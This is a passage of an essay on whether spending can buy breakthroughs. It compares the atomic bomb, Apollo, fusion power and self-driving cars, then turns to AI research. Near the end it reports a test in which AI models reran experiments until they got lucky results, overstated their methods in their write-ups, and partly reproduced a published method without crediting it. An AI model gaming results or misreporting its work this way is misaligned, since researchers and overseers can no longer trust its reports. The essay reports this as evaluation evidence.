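Los Alamos first planned to detonate both uranium and plutonium with a gun, which would fire one piece of the metal into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the pieces have met, the bomb fizzles. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who led the discovery of plutonium, had warned that plutonium left in a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons by itself. Measurements on the first reactor-made samples confirmed this. On 17 July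 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun, so the factories at Hanford, which cost $390 million, were about to produce a metal that no working design could use.

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from every side at once until it is dense enough to explode. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, which largely agrees with Martin and Halina, calls implosion "completely novel and unknown" at the time. One physicist compared it to crushing a beer can without spilling the beer. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around the problem, and the new design worked on 16 July 1945, a day short of a year after the gun was cancelled.

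The episode shows that the bomb project included a problem no one yet knew how to solve, and that the project solved it within a year with money and talent. Bain Capital Ventures goes too far in taking it as proof that technology looks obvious only in retrospect, since Seaborg had foreseen the contamination.

They could do so partly because a small team had already been testing implosion with little support since 1943. Engineers also knew from theory what a good implosion had to achieve, and they could practise on ordinary metals, day after day, without using any plutonium. Even if they had failed, the uranium gun bomb would have worked.

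Another surprise came that September, when the first Hanford reactor started up. It ran at record power for about three hours, then gradually lost power until it stopped, and started again the next morning. The reaction was producing xenon-135, which absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could begin again.

DuPont's engineers had built many more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary, and some scientists had complained about this caution. By loading uranium into the extra tubes, the operators overcame the xenon, and the first finished fuel came out on Christmas Day. DuPont had spent money on protection against a problem it couldn't identify in advance. The physicists' understanding of reactors mattered just as much, because it let them find the cause quickly. When Waymo's cars drove into closed construction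 zones again, months after a recall and a software change, nobody had a theory that could predict which further change would be enough.

### The same physics with less money

Britain and Germany knew much the same physics as the United States, but neither built a bomb during the war. British physicists were ahead in 1941, but their country couldn't afford the factories while it was fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to America. Wellerstein thinks German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding. But Germany never had an industrial programme to produce the material for a bomb.

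The contrast between the American and German bomb programmes is the best evidence that, once the principles are known, money and labour determine who succeeds and when. The comparison is imperfect because Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists. The American advantage was short. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos.

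### A rocket equation from 1903

The central formula of spaceflight was already nearly 60 years old when President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published it in 1903:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at start / mass at end)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the mass falls because the rocket burns its propellant. Apollo's Saturn V rocket had five F-1 engines in its first stage. Their exhaust speed at sea level was 2.6 kilometres per second, calculated from the performance figures in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993). Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust speed stayed the same all the way up, the starting mass would have to be *e*^(9.4/2.6), or about 37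 times the final mass.

So 36 of every 37 tonnes on the launch pad would be propellant, leaving one tonne for tanks, engines and crew. Nobody can build a useful rocket that light. Engineers therefore knew before they designed anything that the rocket had to drop its empty stages on the way up and that the upper stages should burn hydrogen, which gives a faster exhaust. In 2010 Google's engineers had no equation for how many miles of driving or how much computing a robotaxi needs.

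Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the programme's cost at $25.8 billion, or $264 billion in 2019 dollars. The $25.8 billion included $9.4 billion for launch vehicles and $8.1 billion for spacecraft.

NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, offers a rough test of how a smaller budget affects a project whose methods are already known. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, and that Artemis will have cost roughly $105 billion by its own. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy's announcement. Artemis began in 2017 and has not yet landed anyone, although NASA once planned a landing by 2024. Artemis has different hardware and safety rules, and it could build on lessons from Apollo, but the comparison still looks a good deal like Scherer's trade-off,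 in which a slower project costs less.

### Two thousand tests and no complete theory

Engineers could use the rocket equation to calculate the exhaust speed an engine needed, but not to work out how to stop the engine from destroying itself. In 1959 and 1960 they ran 44 tests with full-sized F-1 parts. In 20 of them, the burning fuel set off pressure waves in the chamber far larger than the engine could stand, a problem called combustion instability. According to NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America’s First Trips to the Moon*, the instability could burn through the chamber wall in milliseconds.

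Oefelein and Yang write that basic research on the subject was "in its infancy" in the 1950s. In October 1962 NASA and the engine's maker, Rocketdyne, started an all-out effort called Project First. Over four years they ran about 2,000 full-scale tests. They tried 14 patterns of holes for spraying in the fuel and oxygen, and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal dividers that stand up from the plate containing the holes.

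The tests soon concentrated on one family of patterns with one arrangement of baffles, which accounted for more than 90 percent of them. Most of the progress came from small changes to this combination. In one version, engineers angled some of the oxygen jets away from the baffles, and the time the engine took to settle after a disturbance fell from about 60 milliseconds to under 13.

Waiting for instability to appear by chance would have taken too long, so the engineers caused it. They set off an explosive charge of less than a gram inside the running engine, which roughly doubled the pressure for an instant, and measured how fast the engine recovered. The final design had to settle within 45 milliseconds. From 1967 to 1973, 65 of these engines flew on 13 rockets without any instability.

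Nobody fully understood why the baffles worked. Engines without them never ran stably, but adding more compartments didn't consistently help. In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still described the explanation as conjecture and thought records of full-scale tests were the best guide for designing new engines. The project rested on known theory, but there was no known method for solving this problem. Money solved it by paying for a great many trials, each of which gave a clear result in less than a second.

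The explosive charge let rocket engineers trigger a rare failure as often as they liked, as simulation does for Waymo's engineers. But the F-1 engineers were looking for one kind of failure, while engineers working on rare driving situations have to deal with thousands of kinds, many of which they haven't thought of.

### Fusion power had the theory and the decades

Fusion power challenges the idea that known principles are enough. In a fusion reactor, two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, combine at more than 100 million degrees and release energy. Physicists had fused deuterium with deuterium in the laboratory by 1934, and the United States exploded a fusion bomb in 1952. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated what a power plant requires. The product of the fuel's temperature, its density and the time it holds its heat must exceed a known threshold, which is about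 as exact a target as the rocket equation provides.

Physicists didn't know how to achieve controlled fusion. Magnetic fields can hold the hot gas, called plasma, away from the reactor's walls, but the plasma leaked heat much faster than they had expected. In 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, then withdrew the claim within months. Soviet physicists later reported much better results from a doughnut-shaped machine, the tokamak, and a British team confirmed them in 1969. In 1982 researchers in Germany came across a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled how long the plasma held its heat. Physicists still can't fully derive this improvement from theory. They size new machines with a formula fitted to the results of old ones, much like the scaling laws for driving.

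In 1997 a European tokamak in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. The American National Ignition Facility, which heats fuel with lasers and cost about $3.5 billion, aimed by 2012 to get more energy out than the laser light put in. Computer models had predicted success, but the facility didn't reach that goal until December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

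At the end of 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity. ITER, a large international tokamak in southern France, should eventually produce ten times the power that heats its plasma. Its builders first planned to start it in 2016, but their 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034 and full operation with tritium in 2039. By mid-2025, private investors had put nearly $10 billion into fusion start-ups. One of the best funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC, which it aims to switch on in 2027.

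People who blame fusion's slow progress on a lack of money point to a plan that the American government's energy research agency published in 1976. It projected when a demonstration power plant would be ready at different levels of spending, from about 1990 with the maximum useful effort to never if budgets stayed roughly the same. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it never provided the money, and by the late 1990s the annual budget for magnetic fusion was about half its mid-1980s peak. On this view, nobody has tried a crash programme for fusion, so its slow progress doesn't show what money can do.

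Others answer that the planners of 1976 were guessing. They wrote before the German discovery of 1982. Engineers still haven't shown that a reactor's walls can survive years of neutron damage, or that a plant can make enough of its own tritium.

The lack of a material that no budget could have bought in 1976 also held fusion back. The power a tokamak of a given size can produce rises with about the fourth power of its magnetic field, so a field twice as strong gives about 16 times the power. SPARC can be small because its magnets use a kind of superconductor that physicists discovered in 1986 and manufacturers could supply in useful lengths only in the 2010s.

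Both sides are partly right. More money in the 1980s would probably have produced an ITER-sized machine decades earlier, which would have settled many of the open questions about plasma. But it probably wouldn't have produced a plant that could compete with coal. Even with the money and the models, the National Ignition Facility took ten years longer than planned.

### Which features did the work?

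The bomb, the Moon rocket and fusion can now stand beside driverless taxis.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | Apollo | Fusion power | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known principles | Yes, from 1939 | Yes, from 1903 | Yes for the reaction, only partly for holding the plasma | No |
| Clear test of success | One explosion | One landing and return | Electricity at a price people will pay | Safer than people over hundreds of millions of miles |
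| Divides into parts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Quick trials | Yes for implosion, no for the factories | About ten engine tests a week | A decade or more for each large machine | Yes for common events, no for rare ones |
| Priority over other uses | Very high | High | Low | Depends on each owner |

Known principles made the bomb and the Moon landing reasonable bets, but they weren't enough to complete either project, and they haven't been enough to achieve fusion power. Engineers used them mainly to decide what to aim for and to work out why something had gone wrong. Driving has no such theory, but engineers had none for combustion instability in rocket engines either, so the lack of one can't be the whole reason self-driving took so long.

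Quick trials explain more than known theory does about why money worked. Engineers could use it to solve implosion and the F-1 engine's combustion instability because tests were cheap, failures showed at once and they could try again within days. Money has done much less for fusion, where a budget ten times larger might have paid for two or three big machines at once but not for ten a week. In its early years, self-driving resembles the F-1 engine, because a test car finds a new mistake every hour. Later it looks more like fusion, because the remaining mistakes take millions of miles to appear.

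The standard for success mattered at least as much, though comparisons with the Manhattan Project usually overlook it. All three bombs of 1945 exploded, and six of Apollo's seven attempted landings succeeded. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning about cars, 65 engine flights without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one engine in 22 would fail. That was good enough for 13 flights, but not for Waymo, which gives half a million rides a week. By Apollo's standard, Google had succeeded by 2010, when its cars finished their ten routes, for well under $300 million. Doug Field of Ford may have been right that building a robotaxi is harder than putting a man on the Moon, if only because a robotaxi has to work every day.

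Dividing the work helped the wartime and Apollo engineers because each team knew what its part had to deliver. Hanford could make plutonium while Los Alamos worked out how to detonate it. A modular driving system also divides the work, but how good its perception has to be depends on how its planner reacts to perception errors. Engineers therefore discover many faults only when the whole car is in traffic.

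The bomb project's priority got it things that money alone couldn't buy. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, or nearly one American in a thousand. Gosling writes that the Oak Ridge site used a seventh of the country's electricity, but Wellerstein thinks that far too high and, citing another historian's search of the power records, gives about 0.9 percent. Myers found that scientists today want several times the usual grant to move slightly away from their subject. In 1943 Oppenheimer could recruit scientists by appealing to the war instead.

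The self-driving companies had the money. Waymo, Cruise and Apple have spent about $35 billion between them, and Martin and Halina put the cost of the bomb in the same range, at roughly $30 billion in modern money. But the companies spent it separately, competed for the same engineers and kept much of what they learned to themselves. A single programme with first claim on the best people would have wasted less. It might also have backed one approach too early, as the Manhattan Project would have done if its leaders had pursued only the plutonium gun.

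## What does the self-driving record say about spending on general AI?

Martin and Halina doubted a crash programme in AI because its principles are unknown. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) raises a similar doubt based on self-driving cars. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, so neither was hostile to the technology. They entered an essay contest on the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, meaning AI that would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that had to go right, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4 percent.

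Driving mattered to them because they thought it was far easier than AGI. Apes, rats and even goldfish have learned to drive in a limited way. They reasoned that if companies chasing a huge market couldn't teach a computer to drive, nobody would soon teach one to do everything else. They listed 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023, and judged 27 too optimistic. They also said the industry had spent about $100 billion, but they took that figure from the Bloomberg headline, so it has the same faults.

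They also explained why spending led to such slow progress. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess and similar games by playing against itself, at a rate of 44 million games in nine hours. Each game cost almost nothing, and a simple rule decided who had won. A self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, which takes a fleet, years of work and billions of dollars. They expected AI to learn many other jobs just as slowly.

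### How the driving evidence has aged

Much of this evidence looks weaker in December 2026. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that Waymo had worked for 14 years without matching human drivers. Its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also saw its $30 billion valuation as a sign of struggle, but investors valued it at more than four times as much in February 2026. Their doubts about cost have held up better, since Waymo still loses money on its rides.

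They had allowed for this in a footnote, writing that commercial success for self-driving cars within the decade would not surprise them and that one of them regularly rode in Cruise's cars.

The list of missed dates is also less damning than it looks. Eight of the 31 predictions are Elon Musk's, which gives his optimism a lot of weight. The count also depends on what "arrive" means. Allyn-Feuer counts his 2016 prediction that level 4 cars would not be near commercial use by 2021 as a success, but Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

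Most of the forecasters were still badly wrong about dates, but a technology that arrives later than predicted can arrive well before 2043. Google's cars drove their ten routes in 2010, and the public could ride without a driver ten years later. If the chatbots of 2023 were at the same stage as those cars were in 2010, a ten-year wait would end in 2033, and a wait twice as long in 2043.

The driving record also contributes little to the 0.4 percent. It is relevant mainly to two of the ten steps, inventing the algorithms (60 percent) and finding a way for machines to learn faster than people do (40 percent). Raising both to 100 percent would increase the result only to 1.7 percent. Most of the pessimism comes from the other steps, above all the estimated 16 percent chance of running such a system for less than $25 an hour.

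### Are language models easier to improve with money?

Optimists reply that language models are a better target for spending than cars. They argue that a chatbot's mistakes do little harm, that its training text already existed, and that investors could use scaling laws to predict roughly what they would get. Each of these claims is partly true.

Mistakes matter less when a person can check the work faster than they could do it. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to draft a contract and half an hour to check one, and a model gets four drafts in five right. Checking every draft and rewriting the bad ones takes 1.3 hours on average, so a model with less than one nine of reliability (90%) already saves about two-thirds of the lawyer's time. A person can't check a car's driving faster than the car drives, so a car that needs watching saves no time.

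AI companies could sell unreliable products and spend the income on better ones, as chip makers did. The annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Alphabet's Other Bets segment, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million in its latest quarter.

The advantage shrinks when nobody checks the answers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a charity that set up a chatbot for people with eating disorders and shut it down within days because it gave harmful advice. The charity said it hadn't seen such advice in thousands of test conversations. Text has a long tail too, and it will matter more as companies let AI act without supervision.

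The claim about data was true at first. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the Toronto network and later a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that pretraining's strength was the quantity of text, and that nobody had to think hard about which text to use. Driving companies, by contrast, had to pay people to record their data. But Sutskever also pointed out that the supply of text is finite.

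Companies have since put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its behaviour according to its scores. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams inventing these tasks. He suspected that the teams choose tasks resembling the public tests, which would help to explain why models score so well on tests but do poorly at ordinary work.

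Reinforcement learning is also the best test of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument about slow learning. They compared learning a job to baking a hundred soufflés one at a time, each better than the last, which a machine can't do faster than a cook. In mathematics and programming, though, software can mark an answer immediately, and thousands of copies of a model can practise at the same time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave too little weight to how many valuable tasks are like that. Their argument still holds for work such as running a summer camp, their example, where results come slowly and no program can score them.

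Scaling laws did make pretraining a safer purchase. Sutskever called it a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", because a company that added data and computation knew it would get something. But what the law predicts is how well a model predicts text, which researchers measure as its loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a more useful model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

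| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, mainly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scores 12 points below o3, so a company that had planned only with the scaling law would have spent its money on the wrong model.

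The scaling law that guided the industry's spending also needed correcting. OpenAI's 2020 version led companies to waste money on models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that researchers fixed this mistake only in 2022.

### Bought or discovered?

Sutskever thinks money alone is no longer enough. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried ideas to see what happened, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when they enlarged one recipe. He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thinks the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

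His evidence is that the great ideas needed little computing power. The Toronto network used two graphics cards, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of 2017's processors, which he estimated were equal to about two of today's. He thinks an important idea is still missing, because models generalise far worse than people. A teenager, for instance, can learn to drive in about ten hours. He said he had opinions about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them, for competitive reasons.

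Patel objected that people recognised the transformer's importance only after testing it at larger and larger scales, so a laboratory with 50 ideas still has to find out which one is the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals spend much of their money on serving customers. Patel replied that OpenAI alone was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

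Patel has the stronger argument. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods have little effect, or even do harm, in small training runs and help only in large ones, so a small laboratory could test such a method and wrongly discard it. Sutskever also has an interest in this question because he runs a company with less money than its competitors. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that he expects scaling to keep improving models, but with "something important" still missing.

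A year later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave new evidence that ideas matter. He had led the 2020 OpenAI study of scaling laws, so he does not dismiss the value of computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold a Californian law uses to identify the largest training runs. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Commenters in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) point out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

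Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on computers, so spending on computation can lead to discoveries. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which a slowdown in spending on computers also slows the discovery of new algorithms.

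It is hard to say how much of the progress in general AI came from ideas rather than spending. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for companies catching up to a level others have already reached. Over three years, a sixfold annual gain would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $460,000, and a threefold gain would cut it to about $3.7 million.

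By any of these figures, waiting saves an enormous amount of money. But somebody has to pay for experiments in the meantime, and much of the saving comes from experiments that others paid for.

### The opposite mistake

Anyone who learned from self-driving cars to discount every forecast did badly in 2025 and 2026. Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly, since most of what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

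Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had assumed that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, but it didn't. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning.

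The least accurate forecast was about research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, according to Todd, it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

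Todd's scorecard covers test results and revenue much more than ordinary work. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Radiology, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used as another test case, has followed a similar course to driving. The Toronto researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He now admits he was wrong about radiologists' jobs, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026).

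AI progressed more slowly than forecast in driving and radiology, and faster in mathematics and programming. A wrong proof does almost no harm and a computer can often catch the error, while a wrong diagnosis may hurt somebody and go unnoticed for months. Four fields are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern matches the difference between the F-1 engine and fusion power. It suggests that the self-driving record is a good guide to AI in hospitals or on building sites, but a poor guide to AI in software or mathematics.

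### If money can buy researchers

The case for spending on AI is much stronger if AI can do the research. Myers found that moving human scientists to a new subject is expensive. A company could copy an AI researcher for the price of the computers it runs on, and the copy wouldn't need a career, a visa or a new laboratory.

So far, AI models have been poor at finding new research methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and told them to invent a new training method without internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen that method.

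On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the legitimate part of the gain was 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved nothing. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until they got a lucky result, and they made their methods look newer and better than they were in their write-ups, so the researchers had to check everything by hand.

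The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. They still didn't match it, so carrying out ideas was difficult as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without mentioning it.

The test is harsh in that it compares a single attempt with a published success, when most of what human researchers try fails and is never published. A human team with one attempt and a few thousand dollars would probably have failed too. The test also covers only one method, and new models came out before the researchers finished writing it up.

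Machines seem much more useful as assistants to human researchers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also blacked out most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

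Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI's share was below half. Researchers who work faster need more computers to test their ideas, and Anthropic had every reason to buy them. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

By this formula, ten times as many researchers with the same computers make progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it about 13 times as fast. To go a hundred times as fast, a company needs a hundred times as many researchers and a hundred times the computers. Machine researchers would then change part of the problem from finding an unknown method to making chips and power stations, which people already know how to do. Money helps with making these, but factories take years to build, and Allyn-Feuer and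 Sanders gave only a 46 percent chance that the world would build enough of them by 2043.

Others expect the process to feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the process. This counts against the formula, but METR could only look for bottlenecks at the present speed, and a shortage of computers might not show until researchers were ten times faster.

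Copying researchers also doesn't make their ideas more varied. A thousand copies of one AI model may choose much the same experiments, like the overlapping teams in the simple model. Even Fable 5 and Sol, which came from different companies, fell back on old methods and repeated runs.

If Sutskever is right that models lack some principle of learning, that principle is the missing input, and nobody knows whether AI systems that do research can find it. Even if they can, somebody has to check their results, which is slow as long as their write-ups are misleading. Some facts can also be learned only by observing the world, which takes time. If Waymo had a million AI engineers, they might fix a new fault overnight, but its cars would still have to drive until they encountered it.
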